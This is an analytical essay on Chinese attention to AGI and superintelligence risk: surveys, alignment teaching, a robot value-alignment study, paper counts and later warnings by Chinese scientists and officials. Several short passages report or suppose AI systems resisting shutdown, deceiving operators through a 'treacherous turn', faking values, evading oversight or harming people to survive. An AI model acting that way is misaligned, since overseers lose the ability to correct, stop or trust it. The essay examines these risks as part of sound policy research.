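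Its effect on policy is much harder to find. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety institute back to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Huang's 2018 essay fits that description, but the paper came later, and none of the three people Carnegie singles out as key policy entrepreneurs (Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan) co-wrote it. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has since acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Liu, Huang and Gao had wanted people to prepare early because it might be too late once an AGI could outplan its operators.

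## The 2021 survey on whether strong AI can and should be built

From 18 May to 14 July 2021, Zeng and Sun surveyed people in China with an online questionnaire of 13 questions and received 1,032 valid responses. The survey covered the same danger as the paper by Liu, Huang Tiejun and colleagues, which came out on 1 June. Zeng and Sun didn't publish the results until 2023, so the survey can't have had much influence before ChatGPT.

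About 29% of the respondents worked in AI, roughly half as scholars and half as developers. 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other occupations. The respondents included 63 experts who held honours, such as fellowships, from BAAI or one of three national societies for computing, AI and automation. Those organisations had invited them to take part.

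The researchers recruited many of the others by sharing the questionnaire on WeChat, in their own posts and group chats. Colleagues, students and friends of people who study AI ethics were therefore more likely to see it, and people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it. Because respondents selected themselves, the margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 3 percentage points, is of little use here.

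The 2021 respondents were an unusual group, educated people around Chinese AI research, and their answers do not represent Chinese public opinion. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* ("Chinese citizens' knowledge of and attitudes to AI"; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 15,149 responses to a 2024 national survey, weighted to match the population by sex, region and age. Only 12.5% of citizens in that survey said they knew AI fairly well or very well.

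### What the respondents said

Of all respondents, 68.41% said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13% said that people should develop it. The honoured experts gave very similar answers:

| Statement | All respondents | Honoured experts | Gap, in numbers of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% | About two |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% | About one |
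| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.99% or 68.51% | 69.35% | Less than one |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 68.51% or 68.99% | 75.81% | About four |

The top row is only weak evidence that leading experts were more worried than other people. Its figure of 72.13% is consistent with 44 out of 61 people. Even if those 61 had been a random sample of leading experts, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 61% to 83%. If two of the 44 had answered no, the gap between the experts and other people would have almost disappeared.

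Zeng and Sun call the experts' figure for human willingness to coexist "clearly higher" than the average, although the gap of about 7 points is well within the margin of error. They also swap the two overall figures for coexistence between one part of their report and another. The swap suggests that nobody checked the report very carefully, but it doesn't change any conclusion, because the figures differ by only half a point, or about five people.

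Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least likely to favor building strong AI, at 63.64%, or 35 of about 55 people. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points between a group this small and everyone else, and the actual gap was about 14. The lowest of five groups is also likely to show a larger gap by chance than a group chosen in advance. The result therefore only weakly suggests that these scholars were more cautious, though it fits what philosophers such as Zhao Tingyang had been writing.

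People in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. This may be because they understood the technology better or because they were reluctant to think badly of their own work, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

### How people could see a mortal danger and still want to build it

If the same people answered both questions, at least 45.54% must have said yes to both, because 68.41% and 77.13% add up to 145.54%. The share could be as high as 68.41%, and it would be about 53% if the answers were unrelated. Among the 63 honoured experts, at least 30 must have said yes to both.

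This is less strange than it sounds, mainly because the survey asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, not how big the risk is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly answer yes and still think strong AI well worth building, and the results don't distinguish that person from someone who put it at 90%.

Other surveys asked for probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median researcher gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example through human extinction, and a 20% chance that it would turn out extremely well. A researcher with those views would probably have said yes to both of the Chinese questions.

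Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same mixture of hope and fear among 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. About a third of the sample therefore held both views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that this survey may have been biased towards alarm. If so, the researchers were less fearful than the results suggest, but they could still have been both hopeful and afraid.

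Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar combination of views among the American public. More people supported developing AI than opposed it, and a large majority wanted it managed carefully.

The coexistence answers also suggest that the Chinese respondents saw disaster as possible but not certain. At least 37% must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with people. Some respondents added that harmony would depend mainly on the humans. In a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng similarly says that a shared future needs beneficial humans as well as beneficial AI.

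The survey also asked whether people should develop strong AI, but the results don't show how many of those who said yes meant "only once it is safe". Zhou Zhihua would have answered no and Huang Tiejun yes, but many people probably held a view between theirs.

Zeng's Center for Long-term AI got different results when it offered more choices in a later Chinese poll about pausing large AI experiments. Corvino and Li (2024) report in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and that 90.81% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. People who want development to continue may also want strict rules for it.

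Zeng and Sun nevertheless used the 77% as an argument against a ban, which they said would go against what most respondents wanted. A self-selected WeChat sample can't show what the wider public wants, and most respondents had just said that strong AI threatens human existence. Zeng and Sun argued more convincingly that research on the dangers should start early, because nobody can guarantee that the solutions will be ready before strong AI arrives.

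### When they expected it

The most popular date for the arrival of strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun thought Chinese scholars might expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign scholars do, but they based this on a faulty comparison.

The survey paper reports that 89.08% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date for the arrival of strong AI. It compares this figure with a result from Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, in which AI experts typically named 2109 as the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. But the 89.08% includes everyone who gave any date, so it shows how many respondents thought strong AI would arrive eventually, not when they expected it.

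Corvino and Li later made the mistake worse by writing that around 90% of the Chinese respondents believed strong AI would appear only "after 2120". That can't be right if 2050 was the most popular answer.

A rough but fairer comparison is with the year by which foreign experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The median answer was 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, and 2061 among Walsh's AI experts. The date the Chinese respondents chose most often falls between the two.

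The AI scholars and developers gave slightly inconsistent answers. About 76% said that strong AI could be achieved, yet about 88% gave a date for it. Some of the doubters probably meant only that current technology couldn't achieve it, which was one of the reasons respondents gave.

The honoured experts also answered a question about how far autonomous AI, meaning AI that copes with a changing environment by itself, could get by 2030. Of the 62 who replied, 13 said it would reach at most the level of a fruit fly, ten said a rat, and three said a human. Five each chose the marmoset, the zebrafish and the nematode worm. Another 17 thought autonomous AI wouldn't exist by 2030, and four thought it impossible.

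Most of these experts saw strong AI as an existential danger, though hardly any of them expected it within nine years. A person can expect a danger to arrive late and still think it a danger, so a late forecast doesn't show a lack of concern, though it is often read that way. In 2016 the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled 80 fellows of the main international AI association, and 92.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said it would never come. His article ran under a headline saying that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat, although he had asked them about timing.

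### What they feared

Respondents could also describe the risks in their own words. According to Zeng and Sun, the most common worry was that people would not be able to control strong AI, which might then challenge or even destroy humanity. Many respondents wrote about unemployment, unfairness and a wider gap between rich and poor. Some expected machines to replace, enslave or rule people, and the responses included the phrase "machine tyranny".

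The honoured experts gave more specific reasons, citing self-awareness, unlimited lifespan, competition with humans for resources, attacks on people who don't share the machine's ideology, and the lack of any trustworthy guarantee. Zhao Tingyang had hoped that boundless energy would prevent this conflict over resources.

These answers are better evidence of attention than the percentages, because respondents had to supply the idea themselves. Loss of control even came ahead of unemployment, a much more familiar worry. But the question asked for risks, and some respondents may have taken the idea from films or from another question on the same form, which mentioned a risk to human existence. Without counts for the different fears, it is impossible to tell how far ahead loss of control was.

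Answers to the matching question about benefits give some idea of how much effort respondents made. About 73% named a benefit, such as higher productivity or machines to do dangerous work. Another 4% said there were no benefits, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms were greater, and 23% left the box empty.

Zeng and Sun classify all of these fears, including the destruction of humanity, as "ethical issues". Wang Yanyu had complained about this kind of classification the year before.

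### Researchers with Chinese degrees

Several international surveys of the period divided AI researchers by region, but "Chinese" in them means researchers who took their first degree in China.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave this a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The gap between China and the United States was wider, at 28 years versus 76.

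By itself, this shows optimism about the technology. It isn't evidence of worry, since a researcher could expect such machines soon and welcome them. Later results also make the regional gap look less solid. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people with Asian undergraduate degrees gave forecasts 49% shorter than people with North American ones, but the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for question wording. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues found a gap of only 11 years between Asia and all other regions combined.

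The 2016 survey also shows that researchers' agreement with a claim is weak evidence of how much attention they give it. Grace and colleagues showed researchers an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than work on other problems in the field. Asked how much they had thought about when such machines would arrive, 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". This question measures attention directly, though the published results combine all countries. The published results of the 2021 Chinese survey include no equivalent question.

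The 2019 survey reported by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* provides the most useful figures on Chinese attention. Researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4. Those with first degrees from China averaged 1.98, and those with first degrees from the United States averaged 2.48. But the group with Chinese degrees gave a higher average rating to the importance of making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, at 2.53 against 2.19 on a scale from 0 to 3.

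People with Chinese degrees thus seem to have known less about the field but to have cared about its aim at least as much once it was described to them. The groups were small: the gap in familiarity, based on groups of 42 and 56 people, is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap in importance, based on groups of 23 and 31, is not. Very few respondents were doing research in China, so the figures mostly describe people who had left. Zeng and Sun's respondents are closer to the research community in China, but Zhang and colleagues drew their sample from a known list of authors and asked a better question.

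### The students of 2024

The lowest figures for Chinese concern date from after ChatGPT's release. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities through online forums that only current students can use. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17.32% gave a worried answer and 63.71% gave an unworried one.

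The questions were too different to conclude that concern fell from 68% to 17% in three years. The 2021 question was about strong AI, so even someone who thought it impossible could agree that it would be dangerous. The students answered about AI in general, and only half of them thought it would ever be more intelligent than humans. They also said how worried they were, and people can accept that a risk exists without worrying about it. The survey team explains in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it set no time limit, so a student who thought the danger was centuries away had little reason to report being worried.

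Another weakness of a ranking is that something must come last. When the same students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. American adults, like the students, had put AI last on a nearly identical list of extinction threats.

Elite students may worry less about AI than other people, which could explain the Chinese students' low figure as much as their nationality does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two American polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70% of voters in 2023.

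Still, ranking AI against other dangers is a more demanding test of attention than answering a yes-or-no question, because the students had to weigh AI against nuclear war. Second-hand reports also suggest that concern was limited. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew Chinese AI research described wide scepticism about an intelligence explosion, which Liu and colleagues had warned would end in catastrophe by default.

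In their 2021 survey, Zeng and Sun asked about existential risk, with help from BAAI and three national societies. Their decision to ask is firmer evidence of attention that year than the 68% who agreed with them. Tang and colleagues analysed ten questions about AI from the 2024 national survey, on matters such as knowledge, use, jobs and confidence in China's progress. In that survey, 48.4% of citizens were as worried as they were hopeful about AI in daily life, but none of the ten questions mentioned extinction or loss of control.

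## Alignment research and teaching in China by the end of 2022

In 2021 Zeng and Sun called for early research on the dangers of strong AI, and Liu and colleagues admitted that China was behind on AGI safety. Some research and teaching did start before ChatGPT was released, much of it centered on the ideas of one American professor.

### Russell's book and the first lectures

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues against giving machines fixed goals, because a capable machine will pursue its goal even if its designers left out something important. He wants machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

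The uncertainty is supposed to keep the machine correctable. Suppose (this example is not Russell's) that a machine's plan has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 20. Going ahead without a check gains 4 points on average. If the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one and switch the machine off in time, the average rises to 8. A machine designed to pursue its owner's goals therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that it is right, or if the owner can't judge the plan, which is quite likely when the machine is much more capable than people.

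The Chinese translation of Russell's book is weak evidence of special interest, because Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists ten languages in which the book has appeared. Endorsements from two leaders of BAAI are better evidence, since Russell argues in the book that the usual way of building AI is unsafe. By the end of 2021, Huang Tiejun and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had both endorsed the Chinese edition, and Zhang had discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at BAAI's annual conference. BAAI was one of the first Chinese organisations to build large language models.

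They didn't follow it with much research. BAAI "has not been a major producer" of work on AI safety and security, according to Logogram. The dialogue with Russell was also an exception, as neither BAAI's conference nor the World AI Conference in Shanghai held a session devoted to the risks of the most advanced AI before 2023.

Concordia Consulting, Brian Tse's organisation, did most of the teaching. It was active by early 2022 and ran China's first lecture series on alignment that year. The speakers included Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all working in the United States or Britain. Concordia also translated several English works on alignment into Chinese to attract an audience. Students in China could now hear the arguments from some of the people who had developed them, but would probably have struggled to find a supervisor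 in the country who worked on the same problems.

There is less evidence that Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI was active before 2023. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute listed Zeng as director of a Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety and didn't mention the newer centre. The centre's poll on pausing large AI experiments referred to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Zeng's own interest is well documented, and he had been working on the subject since at least 2018.

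### Robustness before goals

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) divides the technical work into robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness work includes defending systems against attacks, such as altering a few pixels to fool an image classifier. Reward learning, which tries to have a system learn what people want, is the closest of the three to Russell's concern.

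Chinese researchers were strong in robustness and had done considerable work on interpretability, especially in computer vision, but few worked on how to specify goals. One likely reason is that businesses would pay for robustness. A bank that uses face recognition, for example, will pay to stop fraudsters from fooling the system. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua professor who had told colleagues that real AI was far away, was also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Nobody was yet selling a machine capable enough to make Russell's problem of specifying goals urgent.

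In a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang Bo said he had expected people to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached or surpassed human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to predict and control, which he called an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. He recommended thorough evaluation and supervision from research through to use.

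Such work would help only partly with AGI. Making OpenAI's boat-racing program more robust would not have made it safer, since it would only have pursued the wrong reward more reliably. Interpretability could help more, because researchers who can read a system's goals might notice a bad one. But researchers who understand how a network recognises a cat are still far from knowing whether a planning system intends to deceive its operators.

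### Three robot scouts and a commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a prominent paper in Science Robotics, describes robots that infer a person's goals while working with them. Its senior author was Song-Chun Zhu, who by then ran the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

The task was a computer game in which a human commander and three robot scouts have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold. Before the game starts, the commander receives percentages showing how much each of these four goals matters. The scouts don't see the percentages, and the commander can't steer the scouts.

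In each round, every scout proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects. If the commander rejects it, the scout makes a new plan from the team's latest estimate of the percentages and carries it out without asking again.

The scouts learn from the answers in two ways. They assume that an accepted route probably fits the commander's priorities better than a rejected one, while allowing for mistakes. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, so they consider which other answers the commander could have given. If the commander accepts a quick route and rejects a detour for gold, the answers taken literally suggest that time matters more than gold. But a helpful commander who thought gold nearly as important might have accepted both routes to avoid misleading the scouts, so the rejection also suggests that the difference is large. With this method the scouts can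 learn during a single game of about 16 rounds, without a large set of examples.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on American psychology students and analysed the results of 135, in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. The second also got a one-sentence reason for each proposal, and the third got a full explanation of the scouts' expected gains and losses and of how their estimate of the priorities was changing.

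The researchers scored the scouts by correlating their ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief reasons and 0.5 with full explanations. If ties are ignored, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the six pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

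The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement must have come from the students, who gave more useful answers when they knew from the explanations what the scouts were trying to do. The full explanations didn't help the scouts significantly more than the one-sentence reasons, and they lengthened the average game from 22.5 to 32.3 minutes. They did help the students get better at judging what the scouts believed, while students who saw only proposals didn't improve at this. Trust in the scouts was about the same in all three groups.

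The results may look tidier than they were, because the researchers dropped 13 participants whose alignment scores were unusually high or low. They also left whether better alignment improved the team's performance for later work.

### Does the robot paper address AGI risk?

Yuan and colleagues begin with Wiener's warning about the purposes people put into machines and cite Russell's *Human Compatible*. Their scouts are a small working example of Russell's proposal. The scouts start out unsure of a person's priorities and learn them from that person's choices. Most Chinese safety researchers had not worked on this part of the alignment problem.

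The group's meaning of alignment differed somewhat from Russell's, though. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) describes "value alignment" as a state in which the user can understand why the robot acts as it does and the robot can infer the reasons for the user's actions. Two rivals could understand each other that well and still want different things. The difference hardly matters in the game, because the programmers made the scouts act on whatever priorities they inferred.

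The programmers had also chosen the four goals in advance, so the scouts only had to learn how much each one mattered. A commander who cared about something else, such as not frightening people who lived nearby, could not teach it to them. The scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, and the game guaranteed that they would reach their destination.

The biggest difference from AGI risk is that the programmers built the scouts to base their explanations on their actual estimates, so the scouts had no reason to deceive anyone. A machine preparing what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn could write reassuring explanations, and a user who studied them carefully might be fooled more thoroughly. The experiment is decent evidence that a cooperative machine can learn some human priorities quickly, but it doesn't show how to make a much more capable machine cooperative or how to check that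 it is.

It is also debatable how Chinese the research was. Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) credits a team led by Zhu at Peking University. But according to the research paper, the money came mainly from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and the researchers did most of the work at two University of California campuses. Three of the nine authors had joined Peking University or BIGAI by the time of the later analysis and writing.

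Still, Zhu had set the direction of the research, and he took it to Beijing. BIGAI later published more on the subject, including *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which is about household robots that take people's preferences into account. By the end of 2022 China had a group with experience in teaching machines what people want, though the group had gained most of it in California.

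### Counting the papers

The best available counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* estimates that researchers worldwide published 31,270 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI articles. Of the safety articles, 36% had American authors and 12%, or roughly 3,750, had Chinese authors. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, ranks China second to the United States.

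Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up 5% of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of Chinese ones. China published about a third as many safety papers as the United States, but safety's share of its AI research was only a fifth as large because China published more AI papers overall. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the five institutions with the most AI articles are all Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with nearly 20,000.

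Neither measure is close to a count of work on AGI. The main groups of papers in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning (tampering with the examples a system learns from), algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A paper about a biased hiring program counts the same as one about a machine that resists being switched off. A paper can also count for more than one country, so the one about robot scouts would count as both Chinese and American.

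Safety was a small and neglected field everywhere, not only in China. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper at three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 0.3% of those accepted in 2019 were about safety. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with ETO's, because the two cover different papers and define safety differently.

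ETO also counts only articles in English, and much Chinese research appears in Chinese. Hannas and colleagues searched China's main database of academic journals and found almost 3,700 articles on AI published in 2020 by just three universities. ETO's figures probably leave out most of what Chinese philosophers wrote about superintelligence.

Concordia AI (formerly Concordia) compiled a more specific dataset of safety papers with substantial Chinese authorship for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), but it begins in April 2023, too late for this period. It also covers only research on the most advanced models and on AI for science, so it would have excluded the robot paper even if it had started earlier.

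There seems to be no published count of Chinese-language work on the risks of strong AI or superintelligence, and a simple keyword search would not produce a good one. Hannas and colleagues' bilingual list of search terms for tracking general AI gives 知识爆炸, literally "knowledge explosion", for "intelligence explosion" and 超智能 for "superintelligence". Liu and colleagues wrote 智能爆发 for the first, and the standard term for the second is 超级智能, so a search for either term on the list would miss the usual wording. Any total would be close to a guess until somebody reads the articles and sorts them by hand.

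### The effort to build general AI

Work on building general AI is much easier to find. In a 2022 CSET study, Hannas and colleagues describe about 30 Chinese organisations whose research they thought might lead to general AI, through machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces.

In 2017, a national deep learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu announced that it would build "a research platform for general AI". China has had an annual conference on AGI since 2016. Xiamen University, though far from the main centres of AI, had 20 people working on an artificial brain between 2008 and 2011. By 2018, military academics had called for more research on using AGI and superintelligence in weapons.

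In May 2021 Zeng's institute, the Institute of Automation, joined Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan in planning a platform for "autonomous and controllable general AI". The Chinese phrase for "autonomous and controllable", 自主可控, usually refers to technological self-reliance rather than safety.

Funding records are incomplete, but Hannas and colleagues found 118 grants from the national science foundation in 2018 and 2019, worth about $13.7 million, for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. That total excludes two unusually large grants for brain mapping and imaging, worth $13 million together. Hannas and colleagues call all of this work a precursor to AGI, which is a stretch for some of it, since brain maps also have medical uses. But even a small part of the money would have paid for a serious programme on alignment.

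Their chapter on expert views quotes 11 scientists, all of them favourable to general AI. Huang Tiejun called superintelligence an "evolutionary trend" and said that human limitations shouldn't restrict technology. Gao Wen, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI risks, said that AI was at a critical stage on the way to strong AI and that China would lead the world by 2030. Zeng argued for generality on safety grounds, saying that a narrow system is likely to meet situations its designers didn't expect and that some general ability might help it cope. Such ability could help a delivery robot handle unexpected snow, but it could also help a system get around people trying to stop it.

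The chapter is good evidence that leading scientists wanted general AI, but weak evidence that they weren't worried about it, because Hannas and colleagues chose statements that supported their argument that the research establishment welcomed the technology. The 11 don't include Zhou Zhihua, who had asked colleagues not to pursue strong AI, but they do include Huang, Gao and Zeng, who had all put their names to warnings about its risks.

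The study also reports a 2020 survey of two groups of Chinese AI researchers, 74% of whom thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI. Among those who didn't specialise in brain-inspired AI, half expected AGI by some route within five to ten years. Hardly any of Zeng and Sun's honoured experts expected it that soon. Different definitions of AGI probably explain part of the gap. Anyone who expected human-level AGI by 2030 had a strong reason to work on its safety immediately, but very few Chinese researchers were doing so.

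Hannas and colleagues suggest that China might move faster by ignoring "safety concerns that hobble other nations", but they give no example of a Chinese laboratory doing this. Elsewhere they list announcements of AI safety research among the possible signs of an organisation's progress towards advanced AI. This makes some sense, because a laboratory has more reason to study control once it expects to build something hard to control. An outside observer could therefore read the same announcement as a sign of caution or of ambition.

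### Foreign ideas and domestic initiative

Most of the technical ideas came from abroad, but Chinese institutions paid for or hosted much of the activity.

| Work | Main source of the ideas | Who paid for it or hosted it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on AGI risks, 2021 | Bostrom | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Survey on strong AI, 2021 | Zeng and Sun | BAAI and three national societies helped to reach experts |
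| Dialogue on *Human Compatible* | Russell | BAAI |
| Lectures on alignment, 2022 | Speakers from the United States and Britain | Concordia, in Beijing |
| Robot paper, 2022 | Zhu's group, mostly in California | Mainly DARPA |

Concordia AI is hard to classify as either Chinese or foreign. Its own *AI Safety in China #1* describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise that no government or political group funds. This rules out the Chinese state and DARPA as sponsors but doesn't identify the actual ones. Its curriculum was largely foreign, but its founder had close ties to Chinese researchers, and much of its work was introducing the Chinese and foreign sides to each other.

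Researchers can borrow ideas and still have a serious interest in a subject. Huang was writing about machines that surpass people in 2015, years before he endorsed Russell's book, and the book gave him a better account of a problem he already recognised. Chinese institutions also sought Russell out. Tsinghua University's *Stuart Russell* lists him among the chief scientists of one of its institutes, but doesn't give the date he joined.

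The reliance on foreigners mattered more for teaching and technical research. Chinese writers had produced their own arguments about whether to build strong AI, from Liu Yidong's work on dangerous knowledge to Zhou's plea for restraint, but these didn't include experiments that a computer science student could run. Russell's proposal could be tested experimentally, and Zhu's group had shown that a version of it could work in a game. The senior people best placed to take this further were mostly doing other work. Huang was leading an institute that built large models, Zeng was designing brain-inspired AI, and Zhu was trying to create general AI.

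## How the record before 2023 compares with the warnings that followed

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Zeng Yi had signed two international warnings about advanced AI. In March 2023 he signed one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and in May he signed another that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. In 2019, the clause in his Beijing AI Principles had only encouraged research on "potential risks".

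### Who spoke

Before 2023, most people in China who warned about AGI or superintelligence were researchers speaking for themselves. Diplomats and national leaders have since joined them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes several. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries" at Davos in January 2025. Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

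Some of the scientists were also new to the subject, or at least to speaking about it in public. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. In July 2024 Yao told the Shanghai conference that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues and MIRI cite only warnings Yao gave after ChatGPT's release, but neither set out to trace his views before 2023, so there may be earlier ones.

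When Zhang Ya-Qin questioned Hawking in 2017, he asked about data-driven computing rather than the risks of advanced AI, though one question is weak evidence that he was indifferent to them. By 2023, he was comparing AI to nuclear technology and saying that it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. In July 2024, he spoke about loss of control and existential risk at a forum in Shanghai. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, reports that he wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety.

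Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, the chair of the national expert committee, also co-wrote an article with Bengio, Hinton and others in *Science* in May 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

| Person | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | May 2019: encourage research on superintelligence's "potential risks" | April 2026: nobody has "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" |
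| Gao Wen | June 2021, as co-author: an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic | July 2024: AGI brings technical and ethical dangers |
| Xue Lan | June 2019: privacy, machine ethics, safety and deepfakes | May 2024, as co-author: "irreversible loss of human control" |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | April 2017: what comes after data-driven computing? | July 2024: loss of control and existential risk from AGI |
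| Xi Jinping | October 2018: analyse and prevent potential risks | July 2026: "forestall loss of control" |

The pairs aren't equally good evidence. Xue's later phrase comes from an article with many authors. Zeng needed several institutions to accept his earlier phrase, so his views may have changed less than his wording did.

Gao's recommendations hardly changed. Concordia AI's summary of his 2024 talk lists four: making models easier to interpret, controlling their values, writing technical standards and cooperating internationally. All four are in the 2021 paper he wrote with Huang Tiejun and others.

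Huang isn't among the people MIRI quotes, although he had written more about machines surpassing people than any of them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), which compiles statements from both countries, doesn't name him either. Neither collection claims to be complete, so his absence doesn't show that he stopped discussing the subject.

### What they claimed

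Most of the ideas in the later warnings had appeared before 2023. In 2024 Zeng said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and that many people expected it to compete with humans for resources. He was repeating a fear from his 2021 survey. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, wrote about AI systems that harm people to defend their own "right to survive", and said this would lead to disaster for humanity.

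The later warnings were more often about systems that already existed or seemed close. Liu, Huang and their co-authors had said in 2021 that there was no need to worry about AI while it was weak and under control. In June 2025 Yao said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". By then there was some evidence for such concerns. Singer and colleagues cite reports from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic of models that deceived people to reach an objective, pretended to share human values or evaded human oversight.

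The demands also became more specific. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Wasil and Durgin quote its 2023 calls for leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and for red lines that would require immediately shutting down an AI system and all its copies. Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu had proposed harsh measures earlier, but they were historians of science with little influence over AI laboratories, whereas Yao trains many of the people who go on to found China's AI companies.

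In 2025 a Chinese standards body warned that people might lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because AI models had learned it from their training data. Liu Yidong had earlier made a very similar argument about "knowledge that causes destruction", although there is no sign that the warning's drafters had read him.

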